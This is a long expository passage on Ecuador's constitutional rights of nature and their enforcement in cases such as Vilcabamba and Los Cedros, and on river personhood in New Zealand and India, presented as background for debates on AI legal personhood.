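# Ecuador's constitutional rights of nature as a precedent for AI legal personhood

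## What Ecuador's constitution grants to nature

In September 2008, Ecuador's voters approved a new constitution with a chapter on the "Rights of nature". No country had put such rights into its constitution before. Writers on the legal status of AI cite the chapter, usually together with river personhood in New Zealand and India, as evidence that a legal system can give rights to something that is neither a human nor a group of humans. Five short articles set out what Ecuador granted, and interpreting them requires some basic legal vocabulary.

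### Persons and standing

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, whose basic rights the law recognises rather than creates. A company is a juridical person (also called a "fictional" or "artificial" person), which exists only because the law provides for it. People speak and sign for the company, but the company itself holds the rights and owes the debts. If a driver crashes into a bakery company's warehouse, the company sues the driver and keeps the damages, and its shareholders have no claim of their own. If the company does not pay for its flour, the miller sues the company.

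Standing is the entitlement to bring a claim before a court. If a driver damages a bakery's warehouse, the bakery has standing because the damage is its own, but a neighbour who liked the look of the building does not. In environmental cases, requiring claimants to show their own injury can leave nobody able to sue. *Convivencia of the Third Kind* (Puder, 2025) recounts the best-known example, *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), in which a conservation club tried to stop a ski development in a Californian valley. The US Supreme Court ruled that the club lacked standing because it had not alleged an injury of its own, and the valley, which faced the damage, could not sue.

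Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, addressed this problem in "Should Trees Have Standing?" (1972), written while the case was still pending. He proposed legal rights for forests, rivers, oceans and the natural environment as a whole, reasoning that if courts hear claims in the names of companies and trusts, which are legal fictions, they could do the same for trees. *The Rights of Nature Go from Theory to Reality* (Tănăsescu 2025) explains that under this proposal nature would sue in its own name and for its own benefit, so a remedy would go to the forest rather than to hikers who had lost the use of it. Justice William O. Douglas took up the idea in a dissent in the Sierra Club case, citing ships and corporations as precedents, but it remained mostly theory for decades afterwards.

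### Articles 10 and 71 to 74

Article 10, one of the constitution's general rules on rights, has two sentences in the Constitute Project's English translation, *Ecuador 2008* (2008). One lists persons, communities, peoples and nations as bearers of the rights guaranteed to them in the constitution and international instruments. The other makes nature the subject of "those rights that the Constitution recognizes for it". "Subject" here means a holder of rights, as opposed to an object that others own and use. Nature's entitlement is narrower than a person's because it doesn't extend to rights in international instruments, such as human rights treaties. The drafters also gave nature a separate sentence instead of adding it to the list of persons and peoples. Amendments up to the Constitute Project's *Ecuador 2008 (rev. 2015)* (2015) did not change this wording.

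The main grant, in Article 71, gives nature, or Pachamama (an Andean name often translated "Mother Earth"), "the right to integral respect for its existence" and for the upkeep and renewal of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. People usually shorten this to a "right to exist", which is arguably slightly stronger than the text, because a duty to respect an ecosystem's existence does not guarantee that the ecosystem will survive. The list also focuses more on processes than on individual creatures, although the Constitutional Court has since applied it to a single woolly monkey.

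Article 71 also gives standing to all persons, communities, peoples and nations, who can "call upon public authorities" to enforce nature's rights. The Spanish verb is *exigir*, which Puder translates more closely as "demand"; "call upon" sounds too much like a petition. A claimant need not have suffered personal harm, as the Earth Law Center's *Pacha Mama vs the State* points out, so the requirement that defeated the Sierra Club does not apply. Under the interpretation in Tănăsescu's *Understanding the Rights of Nature* (2022), the claimant does not have to be Ecuadorian either.

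Article 86 sets the procedure for constitutional claims in general. Anyone may file, orally or in writing, without a lawyer and without citing the rule at issue. When the claim is against a public institution, the judge presumes it true unless the institution provides information and proves the contrary. A judge who finds a violation must order reparation and specify who has to do what, and can have public servants dismissed for ignoring the ruling. Under Article 11, no authority may refuse to enforce a right on the ground that the legislature has not yet regulated it. This rule mattered because the legislature did not follow up the chapter with a specific law on nature's rights, so lawsuits became the only way to enforce those rights.

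Article 72 adds a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people. If an oil spill kills the fish in a river, the people who lived off the fishing can claim compensation for their losses, but paying them in full does not satisfy the river's own claim to recovery. For severe or permanent damage, the State must set up the most effective means of restoration. The article expressly includes damage from "the exploitation of nonrenewable natural resources", so the drafters expected mining and drilling to continue. They did not say what condition a damaged place should return to. Tănăsescu raises this problem about an earlier American ordinance, using the example of an abandoned coal pit that has become an oasis for birds. If a company damages the place now, it is unclear whether restoration means bringing back the pit or a landscape from before the mining, and if the latter,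 from which year.

Article 73 requires the State to apply "preventive and restrictive measures" to activities that might wipe out species, destroy ecosystems or permanently change natural cycles, but it does not mention rights of nature. The word "might" makes this a precautionary rule, since the State must act before harm is certain. Article 396 is more explicit that lack of scientific proof does not excuse inaction. Article 73 also bans the introduction of organisms and materials that might definitively alter "the nation's genetic assets", a phrase that treats nature as something the nation has.

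Article 74 gives persons, communities, peoples and nations, rather than nature, the right to benefit from the environment and from the natural wealth that lets them live well. Nobody may appropriate "environmental services" (the useful things ecosystems do, such as pollinating crops), and the State regulates their use. Although the article is in the chapter on the rights of nature, the chapter has no rule for resolving conflicts between this human right and nature's rights. Article 11 doesn't provide one either, because it declares all rights equally important. Tănăsescu worries that a text which treats the two kinds of right as naturally compatible leaves the State, which has a large interest in extraction, to decide between them.

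Summaries differ on how many rights the constitution grants to nature. The Earth Law Center counts three and Tănăsescu four. The translated chapter uses the words "has the right" of nature only twice, once for respect in Article 71 and once for restoration in Article 72. Both rights are very broad. Colón-Ríos and Lostal (2025), in *The Rights of Nature*, compare Article 71 to a bill of human rights that said only that society has a right to a good life. In their view, such a right requires action without specifying what to do, and older legal principles fill the gap. The breadth is useful because no list of specific entitlements could cover everything from a mangrove swamp to a glacier, but it left Ecuador's judges to decide most of what the rights require.

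### Rights or personhood

Scholars distinguish two ways of giving nature legal status. In what Puder calls the Nature Rights Model, nature in general has rights, and virtually any citizen may go to court over them. In the Legal Personhood Model, lawmakers or judges declare a particular place to be a legal person, typically with a named body to represent it. The forest of Te Urewera in New Zealand became a legal person in 2014. It owns itself, and only its board can speak for it. The Whanganui River became a legal person in 2017. Colón-Ríos and Lostal also distinguish between extending rights and extending legal personality, but they treat both as versions of a single "Extension Model" because both give nature something that already existed in the legal system.

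Puder groups Colombia with Ecuador, whereas Colón-Ríos and Lostal group it with New Zealand. Spain's 2022 law on the Mar Menor lagoon is also hard to classify because it combines legal personality, a list of rights and a set of guardians. But both accounts agree that Ecuador gave nature rights.

Nature in Ecuador lacks much of what the bakery company has. The five articles on its rights impose no duties on it. Article 83 lists the duties of Ecuadorians, which include respecting the rights of nature, and a 2015 procedural code bars lawsuits against nature. The five articles also give nature no property. Article 1 makes nonrenewable resources inalienable assets of the State, and the constitution recognises private, public and collective property alongside nature's rights, a combination that *The Systemic Theory of Law in the Jurisprudence of Nature in Ecuador* (Ávila Santamaría, 2024) calls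 contradictory. A hillside can therefore have rights while the State owns the copper under it and a farmer owns the pasture on top.

The drafters did not appoint a guardian for nature. The 2015 code allows the Ombudsman, a public office for the defence of rights, to act for nature on its own initiative, but any other person may do so as well. Tănăsescu writes that nature's rights have "no appointed voice" and considers this both an asset and a liability. Nobody can suppress nature's claims by capturing a single representative, but Article 71 does not require the people who invoke nature's rights to have its interests at heart. Tănăsescu imagines a shareholder in a sewage-sludge business using the American ordinance, whose rule on standing is narrower than Ecuador's, to argue in court on nature's behalf that a certain amount of sludge is good for it.

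The statement "Ecuador made nature a legal person" is imprecise, because whether it is true depends on the definition of "legal person". If a legal person is anything that can hold rights *or* duties, nature in Ecuador qualifies because it holds rights. Colón-Ríos and Lostal report that a British official used the same link between rights and personality in 2024 to argue the opposite: only something with legal personality can have rights, so the UK does not accept that nature has any. On the traditional definition, which Colón-Ríos and Lostal also cite, a legal person holds rights *and* bears duties, or has the capacity for both, and nature does not qualify. (A newborn baby, which everyone agrees is a person, bears no duties either, but it will normally grow into them.) Tănăsescu (2020), in *Rights of Nature, Legal Personality, and Indigenous Philosophies*, complains that legal writers use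 "legal person", "legal entity" and "legal subject" interchangeably. The Environment & Society Portal, for instance, describes the constitution as establishing Pachamama as a "legal entity". Calling nature a "legal person" can also mislead readers because the term makes them think of a company, with its bank account, contracts and liability for debts, and Ecuador gave nature none of these.

### Who wrote the articles

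The constitution came out of a left-wing turn in Ecuadorian politics under President Rafael Correa. A Constituent Assembly of 130 members began work in the town of Montecristi on 29 November 2007, and 121 of them voted for the economist Alberto Acosta as its president (Carter Center, 2008). Acosta argued publicly for nature's rights and was their most important backer. He resigned in June 2008 in protest at political interference, but the passage of nature's rights was already assured, and the Assembly voted on them on 7 July. The constitution went to a referendum in September, with nearly 64 percent in favour, and was published in the Official Register on 20 October 2008, the date on the National Assembly's *Constitution of the Republic of Ecuador* (2008). Bolivia's Law of Mother Earth came later, in 2010.

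Foreign advisers helped with the drafting. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), an American public-interest law firm, had already helped US towns pass ordinances on the rights of ecosystems. In late February 2008 the Ecuadorian organisation Fundación Pachamama invited Assembly members to a breakfast where two of the firm's staff, Mari Margil and Thomas Linzey, argued for such rights. The Pachamama Alliance's *Pachamama Addresses Ecuadorian Constitutional Assembly on Ecosystem Rights* (2008) puts the audience at 130 and traces the idea to Pennsylvania communities in conflict with mining and agricultural companies. According to CELDF's own announcement, in Scoop's *Ecuador first to legislate rights for nature*, the delegates asked it to draft language based on the American ordinances. CELDF has reason to overstate its role, but Tănăsescu finds clear similarities between the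 American and Ecuadorian texts and attributes them to the direct influence of the same people.

Ecuador's articles do not call nature a person, although CELDF, the firm advising the Assembly, had such wording available. The ordinance of Tamaqua, the Pennsylvania borough where CELDF first developed its formula, declares that natural communities and ecosystems count as "persons" for the enforcement of their civil rights.

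How much the articles owe to Indigenous thought is disputed, but some of the vocabulary certainly came from it. The text uses Pachamama as another name for nature, and the preamble sets the goal of *sumak kawsay*, Kichwa for "good living" (*buen vivir* in Spanish), an Andean idea of well-being in harmony with nature that does not rest on economic indicators alone. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor accordingly describes the reform as having Indigenous foundations. *Do Espanhol às Línguas Indígenas* (Sant'Anna and Romanini, 2026) credits above all the Indigenous movement, and especially its largest organisation, CONAIE, with bringing the Assembly about, and lists the rights of Pachamama among the movement's leading causes.

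Tănăsescu rejects this account of where nature's rights came from and calls the Indigenous relation to them "primarily strategic". He argues that Indigenous philosophies concern relationships with particular places that have names and histories, whereas the idea of a single, abstract Nature with value in itself comes from Western ecology and theology. He adds that the power brokers behind the articles were white settler elites from government and campaign groups, who interpreted Pachamama as a kind of Gaia.

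The two camps are to some extent answering different questions, one about who supplied the wording and the other about why there was an assembly to adopt it. *Constructing the Rights of Nature* (2015), a study based on archival research and interviews, addresses both. It argues that the advocates acted at a key political moment, but succeeded because environmental movements had spent decades raising the issue and because Indigenous organisations were strong enough to press for a "plurinational" state that respected their territories and ways of life. That seems the most plausible reading. There is little evidence that Indigenous organisations wrote the articles. Sant'Anna and Romanini worked without the Assembly's minutes, and their summary of the sixteen demands that CONAIE issued in the 1990s groups them under recognition as nations, discrimination, public services and compensation for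 peasants, but not nature. The evidence that Indigenous organisations influenced the outcome is much better, and Tănăsescu accepts that CONAIE's part in the Assembly strongly influenced the constitution.

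## How Ecuador's courts have enforced the rights of nature

A court first enforced nature's rights in March 2011, in a dispute over rubble from a road widening. Ten years later the Constitutional Court relied on the same rights to stop mining in a cloud forest.

### The Vilcabamba River

In 2008 the Provincial Government of Loja, in southern Ecuador, began widening the road between Vilcabamba and Quinara. *Defending nature* (Suárez, 2013) reports that the government had neither an environmental impact study nor the required licence, and that its contractor dumped rock and excavated soil on the banks of the Vilcabamba River. Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, two foreigners who had bought land on the river, later told Loja's Third Civil Court (Juzgado Tercero Civil) that the debris had caused enormous damage when rain swelled the river in March and April 2009.

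Officials disagreed about whether the roadworks had caused the flooding. An expert assessment for a court inspection in 2009 found that they had not. Inspectors from the environment ministry visited in February 2010, after the two landowners complained. They blamed the roadworks and reported flood damage along 5,000 metres of the river. The ministry gave the province thirty days to produce a remediation plan, but no plan arrived, and the landowners filmed crews blasting with dynamite and tipping the debris into the river.

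The obvious option for the landowners was to sue for damage to their property. When their attorney, Carlos Bravo, discussed using nature's new rights instead, he warned that they would most likely get no compensation. They replied that the money was irrelevant. They sued "in favour of nature, particularly in favour of the Vilcabamba River", as quoted in *La lucha por los derechos de la Pachamama* (Melo, 2011). They asked for an end to the dumping, the return of the river to its natural course, and the removal of the rocks, earth and vegetation already in it.

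The claim was a protective action (*acción de protección*), a fast constitutional procedure that any local judge can hear. Ecuador had no environmental judges, and random assignment sent the case to a civil court and the appeal to a criminal chamber. The civil court dismissed the claim on 15 December 2010, eight days after the landowners filed it, ruling that the defendant had not received proper notice. It did not address the river. On 30 March 2011 the criminal chamber of Loja's provincial court reversed the decision, pointing out that the province's lawyer had appeared at the first hearing.

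Normally a claimant has to prove the harm, and Wheeler and Huddle might have struggled to do so with one official report on each side. The provincial court put the burden of proof on the province instead. Daly (2012), in *The Ecuadorian Exemplar*, finds this consistent with Article 397, which requires the person responsible for an activity, or the defendant, to prove that there is no actual or potential damage. The court also reasoned that the party doing the work usually has the best information about it. Judges had a duty to protect the river until someone could show that the work posed no danger, and evidence of probable harm was enough to support the claim. The court remarked that nature's rights would prevail in a conflict with other constitutional rights, though it had no such conflict to decide. The remark is hard to reconcile with Article 11, which ranks all rights equally.

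The court let the road go ahead. It ordered the province to start carrying out the ministry's 2010 recommendations within five days or face suspension of the works. The province also had to apologise in a local newspaper for building without a licence. The ministry's regional director and the local Ombudsman's office were to monitor compliance. The claimants had asked for the rocks to be taken out of the river, but the operative orders did not directly require this. When the Constitutional Court later reviewed compliance, in *Sentencia N.º 012-18-SIS-CC* (2018), it listed specific recommendations on fuel tanks, contaminated soil, road signs and sites for dumping debris. Restoring the river depended on the remediation plan, which the province was to write itself.

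The province published its apology in June 2011. In November ministry inspectors found fuel spills at the work camp, poor handling of debris and still no remediation plan. In mid-January 2012 the province's environmental managers reported that they had carried out 60 percent of a plan, and by mid-February they reported 100 percent, although the ministry had not yet approved it. Wheeler and Huddle went back to court on 23 March 2012 with an action for non-compliance, which the Constitutional Court hears. According to Suárez, the legal deadline for a ruling was thirteen days after admission, but the Court took six years.

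By the time the Court ruled on 28 March 2018, the ministry had approved the plan and licensed the road, based on an impact study that the province produced after starting work. The ministry told the Court that the province had complied strictly. The Ombudsman's office visited the site and agreed, but it relied on copies of documents and the word of the province's own lawyer. *Ecuador court case* (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026) lists the ruling as a "Compliance Certification".

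Huddle gave a very different account. She told Suárez in May 2013 that the province had removed none of the thousands of tonnes of dirt and rock from the river. She said it had planted some small trees, most of which died, and put up expensive signs announcing that it had restored the bank. Yet the Constitutional Court cites an inspection record from February 2012, a month before the new lawsuit, in which the two landowners say they are satisfied with the work. Both accounts could be true, because the landowners may have been satisfied only with the repairs to their own land, which the Court's summary describes just before it reports their satisfaction. If so, they got their property repaired, although they had sued on behalf of the river, where much of the debris remained.

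### The Los Cedros cloud forest

Los Cedros is a forest of about 6,400 hectares in Imbabura province, in north-western Ecuador. The State declared it a "protected forest" in 1994. Article 407 of the constitution bans mining in the national system of protected areas, but protected forests are not part of that system. In March 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company, ENAMI EP, two concessions that overlap the forest and together cover nearly 10,000 hectares. That December the environment ministry granted an environmental registration, a permit for low-impact work, so that ENAMI and its Canadian partner Cornerstone could begin exploring. A computer system issued the permit automatically once data had been entered.

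The municipality of Cotacachi sued on the forest's behalf in November 2018. A local judge rejected the claim eight days later as a purely administrative matter. In June 2019 the provincial court annulled the exploration permit, but only because the State had failed to consult nearby communities. It did not analyse the rights of nature. The Constitutional Court then selected the case under its power to set binding precedent. The permit was already void when the Court issued its judgment on 10 November 2021 (published on 1 December), but the judgment added much wider orders and reasoning that binds other courts.

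The reasons centre on Article 73, the precautionary rule on threats to species and ecosystems. ENAMI argued that the effects of mining were certain enough for a different rule, prevention, to apply. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) applies prevention to harms whose effects and probabilities are both known in advance, and precaution to the rest. For example, the State can set conditions to limit the damage from silt if engineers know how much a mine will put into a stream and what it will do there. But nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of losing the stream's frogs without knowing which frogs live in it.

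Under the Court's test, the State must take timely and effective precautionary measures when there is a risk of serious and irreversible harm and scientific uncertainty about whether that harm will happen. Los Cedros met both conditions. It had 178 known species at high risk of extinction, and the Court compared causing an extinction to genocide. The forest was also poorly understood. In three nights of collecting, researchers had found 40 species of caddisfly, a small aquatic insect, and about 15 of them were probably new to science. The scientific evidence before the Court described the forest's biodiversity and water, but no technical study addressed how mining would affect them. The Court treated this gap as a reason to stop the project. As in the Vilcabamba case, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted the project to proceed, and ENAMI and the ministry had offered no specific evidence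 that mining would be harmless.

The defendants also argued that because Article 407 bans mining in protected areas, it permits mining elsewhere. The Court disagreed, reasoning that it would be illogical for nature's rights to apply only inside protected areas and that public authorities must therefore respect them throughout the country. This does not ban mining nationwide. Judges must assess each case, and the Court held that precaution must be reasonable and proportionate and that prohibition is only one of the available measures.

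Seven of the nine judges voted in favour, four of them with concurring opinions. Carmen Corral Ponce and Teresa Nuques Martínez dissented. One dissenting opinion objected that a protective action exists to remedy violations that are already happening, whereas precaution concerns risks. It also argued that properly regulated mining does not in itself violate nature's rights, and that the majority had left the State unsure where it could mine. The procedural objection has some force, since the majority relied mainly on risk, but there was also some actual damage. Ministry inspectors had found that crews had felled native trees and cut a trail about 1.5 kilometres long, which in places was wider than the permitted 1.5 metres.

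Gustavo Prieto, in *The Los Cedros Forest has Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), thought the Court's standard of proof was too strict. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement of environmental principles, says that a lack of full certainty does not justify failing to act, but it does not require proof of zero impact before work can start. Prieto feared that few economic activities could pass the Court's test and that judges would have the final say on environmental science. As written, the judgment is narrower, because precaution requires a threat of irreversible harm as well as uncertainty. A gravel pit in worn-out pasture would presumably pose no such threat. For a mine in a little-studied forest, though, it is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied the Court, which doubted that adequate studies were possible.

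The orders were more demanding than those in the Vilcabamba case. The Court:

- prohibited mining and all other extractive activity in Los Cedros, and confirmed the annulment of the environmental registration and the water permits;
- told ENAMI and its partners to leave, remove anything they had built and pay for reforestation;
- gave the environment ministry six months to start a management plan with local communities and scientists, and one year to revise its rules on permits for extractive projects;
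- required the Ombudsman's office to visit the forest every quarter and report back.

Agustín Grijalva, who drafted the ruling as a judge and has since left the Court, recalls in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment* (2025) that some people from nearby communities asked the Court to keep the concessions because the companies brought jobs and maintained the roads. He sees this as a sign of a weak state that offers rural areas little besides mining. In his view, protecting the forest also protected people, because four rivers rise there and supply the surrounding communities with water for drinking, crops and livestock. He may well be right about Los Cedros, but that makes the case a poor test of what happens when the interests of nature and people really conflict. Grijalva regards the ruling as a precedent for other fragile ecosystems, including protected forests where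 the government has granted mining concessions. He also cites a 2023 article by Lena Koehn and Julia Nassl that describes a judicial backlash against the ruling.

### The Aquepi and Monjas rivers

The Constitutional Court applied the rights of nature to two rivers, the Aquepi in 2021 and the Monjas in 2022. In the Aquepi case, the provincial court of Santo Domingo de los Tsáchilas overturned the first judge's decision in April 2020 and ordered reparation. According to the Constitutional Court's *Sentencia 1185-20-JP/21* (2021), a local judge closed the enforcement file that November, satisfied that the authorities had complied, but the Constitutional Court took up the case anyway. Grijalva explains that the Court stressed the river's ecological flow, the water a river needs to keep its structure and natural cycles. In the Monjas ruling, the Court combined the river's rights with several human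 rights, including the constitutional "right to the city", which is residents' right to enjoy their city and its public spaces.

The Vilcabamba, Los Cedros and Aquepi claims all failed before the first judge. Suárez blamed a lack of training for the Vilcabamba dismissal. Two judges of the provincial court told her they had received no environmental training in about four years on the job. In Los Cedros, the Constitutional Court expressed concern that some judges were still not taking nature's rights seriously and told them to stop rejecting such claims as merely administrative.

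Grijalva says that the recent rulings combine science with the knowledge of affected communities, but Tănăsescu finds that Indigenous law mattered little in the Court's river cases. The Los Cedros judgment, although not about a river, fits Tănăsescu's finding better. The Court praised Indigenous knowledge in general terms, but its argument about extinction relied on species counts, camera traps and the international Red List of threatened species.

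### Lawsuits, extraction and the 2025 referendum

The famous rulings are a biased sample because people write less about the cases that nature loses. The political scientists Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin compared thirteen lawsuits in *Can Rights of Nature Make Development More Sustainable?* (2017) and explained the results largely by politics. High-profile challenges to projects that the government wanted tended to fail, while less visible local cases were more likely to succeed and gave judges and lawyers practice with the new constitutional articles.

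Two cases show how much the government's position mattered. In March 2011 the interior minister asked a court to protect several northern rivers from illegal gold mining. Daly recounts that the judge granted the order two months later, and that within two days 580 soldiers had arrived and begun blowing up between 70 and 120 excavators and other machines. In Vilcabamba, where the State was the defendant, the province took almost three months to publish an apology. Campaigners sued over the planned Mirador copper mine in 2013 and lost, partly because the mine was outside a protected area. The Constitutional Court rejected that reasoning in Los Cedros eight years later, but by then Mirador was producing copper.

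Nature's rights have not stopped the growth of extraction overall. Mirador and Fruta del Norte, Ecuador's first large industrial mines, both opened in 2019, and successive governments have kept seeking investment in oil and mining. One of the oil industry's biggest setbacks was an August 2023 referendum in which about 59 percent of voters chose to leave the oil under one block of Yasuní National Park in the ground. The government then missed the one-year deadline for withdrawing. In 2025 President Daniel Noboa's government merged the environment ministry into the ministry of energy and mines. The courts in the Vilcabamba and Los Cedros cases had relied on the environment ministry to make their orders work, and its duties now belong to a ministry that also promotes drilling and mining.

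Noboa also wanted to replace the constitution. On 16 November 2025 he asked voters to approve a constituent assembly, which could have removed or narrowed the rights of nature. More than 60 percent voted against it, leaving the 2008 constitution and its chapter on nature in force.

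## River personhood in New Zealand and India

Ecuador gave rights to nature in general and let anyone enforce them. In March 2017, New Zealand's Parliament and an Indian court instead declared particular rivers legal persons and named people to act for them. New Zealand's declaration was part of a negotiated settlement and was set out in a detailed statute. Two judges issued the Indian declaration out of frustration with officials, and the Supreme Court suspended it within four months.

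### The dispute over the Whanganui River

The Whanganui River runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes (iwi) along it have maintained since 1840 that they never knowingly gave up their rights in it, but the Crown (the New Zealand state) took control of it. From the mid-1880s the Crown removed the weirs Māori used to catch eels and lampreys, to clear the way for steamboats, and some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 law deemed the beds of all navigable rivers to have always belonged to the Crown. The Crown later diverted the headwaters for a hydroelectric scheme without consulting the Whanganui iwi. It acknowledges all this in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, and apologises for breaching the Treaty of Waitangi, its 1840 agreement with Māori.

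Whanganui Māori fought over the riverbed in the courts and before a royal commission from 1938 to 1962. Several findings held that they had possessed the bed in 1840 under their own customs, but they did not get it back. English law also required them to claim title to the riverbed, which did not fit their view of the river as a single whole, inseparable from its people. Whanganui Māori and the Crown signed a settlement deed in August 2014, and Parliament passed the Act in March 2017. The minister for Treaty settlements said that it ended the longest-running litigation in the country's history (RNZ, 2017).

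### What the Act gave the river

Parliament established the river's status in two steps. Section 12 acknowledges how Whanganui Māori understand the river. It recognises Te Awa Tupua ("river with ancestral power" in Tănăsescu's translation) as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". This is an ordinary legal device that works just as well for a company, and it doesn't depend on the river being alive. Kelly (2020) calls the Act the first grant of legal personhood to a river anywhere. That is true only if rivers like the Vilcabamba, which have rights but have not been declared legal persons, are excluded.

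barnoldlaw's *Whanganui Personhood* (2017) notes that Parliament had already used the wording of section 14 for Te Urewera, the ancestral forest of the Tūhoe people, in 2014. In January 2025 Parliament passed a law making the mountain Taranaki Maunga a legal person too. Tănăsescu argues from the Te Urewera case that legal personality does not directly translate Indigenous ideas and could become a "straitjacket" for Indigenous politics.

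A two-person office, Te Pou Tupua, acts and speaks for the Whanganui River. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one member, and the environment minister nominates the other on behalf of the Crown. The two sides jointly appoint both members for three years. The Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Rights of Nature* describes the Whanganui iwi as the river's guardians, which leaves out the Crown's nominee and the other iwi. Members must act in the river's interests. Both nominators must agree to remove a member, so a minister cannot dismiss one alone for opposing the government. A separate group of up to 17 people, with seats for iwi, councils, conservationists, tourism and the power company Genesis Energy, draws up a strategy for the river.

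The river has less influence over planning decisions than one might expect of a legal person. Under many other Acts, officials whose decisions affect the river must "recognise and provide for" its status, or in some cases have "particular regard" to it, and explain in writing how they did so. They may treat that status as decisive, but they don't have to.

The Act also transferred the Crown's parts of the riverbed to the river itself, and Te Pou Tupua cannot sell or mortgage them. The transfer excluded roads, railways and structures. Land that had been national park or reserve kept that status and its existing managers. Private owners kept their rights, and existing permits to use the water remained valid. Anyone who wants to take, dam or divert water still applies to the planning authorities and does not need the consent of Te Pou Tupua, although the authorities may treat it as an affected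 party. Using the bed may require its consent, because the river is now the landowner. The protection of existing permits presumably covers the diversion of the headwaters, which the Crown acknowledges "remains a significant grievance", and if it does, the river's new status cannot be used to reclaim the water.

The river also has its own fund, Te Korotete, which Te Pou Tupua administers. The settlement deed sets the Crown's contribution, and anyone else may contribute. Te Pou Tupua must distribute the Crown's money through a competitive process to support the river's health, but it can use the income to cover its own costs. Like a company, the river owns property, has audited accounts and can owe debts.

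The Te Awa Tupua Act also sets rules for liability. If a jetty that was on the riverbed before the transfer collapses under a tourist, the river is not liable as landowner, and the Crown keeps whatever liability it already had. The same rule covers contamination from when the Crown held the land. The members of Te Pou Tupua are not personally liable for what they do in that role if they act in good faith.

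It is harder to say how well the arrangements have worked. The Leverhulme Centre calls the law robust because it spells out liability, guardianship and funding, but that is a judgment about drafting. Later legislation provides some evidence that the system is in real use:

- In November 2022 the New Zealand Parliament let members of Te Pou Tupua stay in office after their terms expire until the nominators reappoint or replace them, perhaps because appointments were running late.
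- When it passed a fast-track approvals law in 2024, it added an entry to the list of Acts under which officials must recognise and provide for the river's status.
- The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, a later settlement, has a clause for land that may include part of the river's bed.

Lawmakers evidently treat the river's personhood as a normal part of the legal system, but none of this shows that the river is healthier.

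### The Ganges and the Yamuna

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state in northern India, declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons. The case, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, began as a complaint about illegal construction and mining on the bed of the Ganges. In December 2016 the court had ordered evictions from government land, banned mining in the riverbed and given the central government three months to set up a management board. By March the occupants had not been evicted, and an official told the judges that neither Uttarakhand nor neighbouring Uttar Pradesh was cooperating on the board. In the judgment, reproduced in LawWeb's *Whether Ganga and Yamuna Rivers are juristic person?* (2017), Justices Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh called the two states' conduct "a sign of non-governance". They granted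 the rivers personhood because they concluded that saving them required "extraordinary measures".

The Indian judges who recognized rivers as legal persons drew on cases about consecrated Hindu idols, which Indian courts have long treated as juridical persons. When a worshipper leaves a field to a deity, somebody has to own it, and if the priest did, he could sell it and keep the money. The law therefore makes the idol the owner, and a manager, called the shebait, looks after the field much as a guardian looks after a child's inheritance. India's Supreme Court confirmed in 1969 that an idol can hold property and pay tax through its shebait. In 1972 the Allahabad High Court allowed a deity to sue as a pauper.

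In a 1999 case, the Supreme Court distinguished idols that people make and consecrate from "self-revealed" ones, which are products of nature that worshippers discover. Hindus worship both rivers, so the judges in the river case could have argued that a river is a self-revealed idol. They cited the 1999 case and stressed the rivers' sacredness, but based their conclusion on a broader statement from a Supreme Court judgment of 2000. According to that statement, a juristic person may be "any entity, living inanimate, objects or things", and courts recognise one to serve "the needs and faith of the society". This test is not limited to nature or religion, so on its face it could cover a computer program as easily as a river.

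The analogy with idols has a weakness, however. An idol's personhood normally comes with an endowment, which the shebait manages for the purpose the donor chose, but the court gave the rivers no property or fund.

The Uttarakhand High Court gave the Ganges and Yamuna three guardians, whom it called "persons in loco parentis" (in the place of a parent). They were the director of Namami Gange, the central government's programme for cleaning the Ganges; Uttarakhand's Chief Secretary, who is its top civil servant; and its Advocate General, who was to represent the rivers in court. But the Advocate General is also the state's lawyer. If Uttarakhand allowed a town to pump sewage into the Ganges, the same person would be the natural choice to represent both sides. New Zealand's drafters reduced this risk by letting the iwi choose one of the Whanganui River's two representatives.

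Dialogue Earth points out that the ruling's wording closely resembles New Zealand's legislation. Both texts, for example, call the representatives the river's "human face" and describe the river as a source of physical and spiritual sustenance. But the Indian order has no comparable provisions on nominations, funding and liability. It also goes further than New Zealand's legislation by giving the rivers the duties and liabilities of "a living person" rather than those of a legal person.

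Ten days later, the same judges of the Uttarakhand High Court extended the idea in *Lalit Miglani v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017). The petitioner wanted the same status for the Himalayas, glaciers, streams and other bodies of water. The judges noted that the Gangotri glacier, the source of the Ganges, had retreated more than 850 metres in 25 years. They declared glaciers, rivers, lakes, air, meadows, forests, wetlands, springs and waterfalls to be legal persons, with a right to "exist, persist, maintain, sustain and regenerate" that closely resembles the one in Ecuador's Article 71. They added the environmental lawyer M.C. Mehta and an academic director from a judicial academy to the list of guardians, and allowed the Chief Secretary to add up to seven public representatives for communities living near rivers, lakes and glaciers.

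The *Miglani* order made the rights of these things "equivalent to the rights of human beings" and treated harm to them as harm to humans. It is hard to see how anyone could apply this literally, because a farmer who cut hay in a meadow would be injuring a person. The judges remarked that plucking even a single leaf damages the environment.

### The appeal to the Supreme Court

The Uttarakhand government appealed against the *Salim* ruling, asking whether people harmed in a flood could sue the Chief Secretary for damages and whether the state would have to pay (HuffPost India, 2017). The question arises because the order gave the Ganges a living person's liabilities. If the river washed away a village, the villagers could try to sue it, but it has no money, so they would look to its guardians. They might well lose, since it is unclear what it would mean for a river to be at fault. Still,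 the judges had not said who would pay, and they had not protected the guardians as New Zealand's Act protects Te Pou Tupua.

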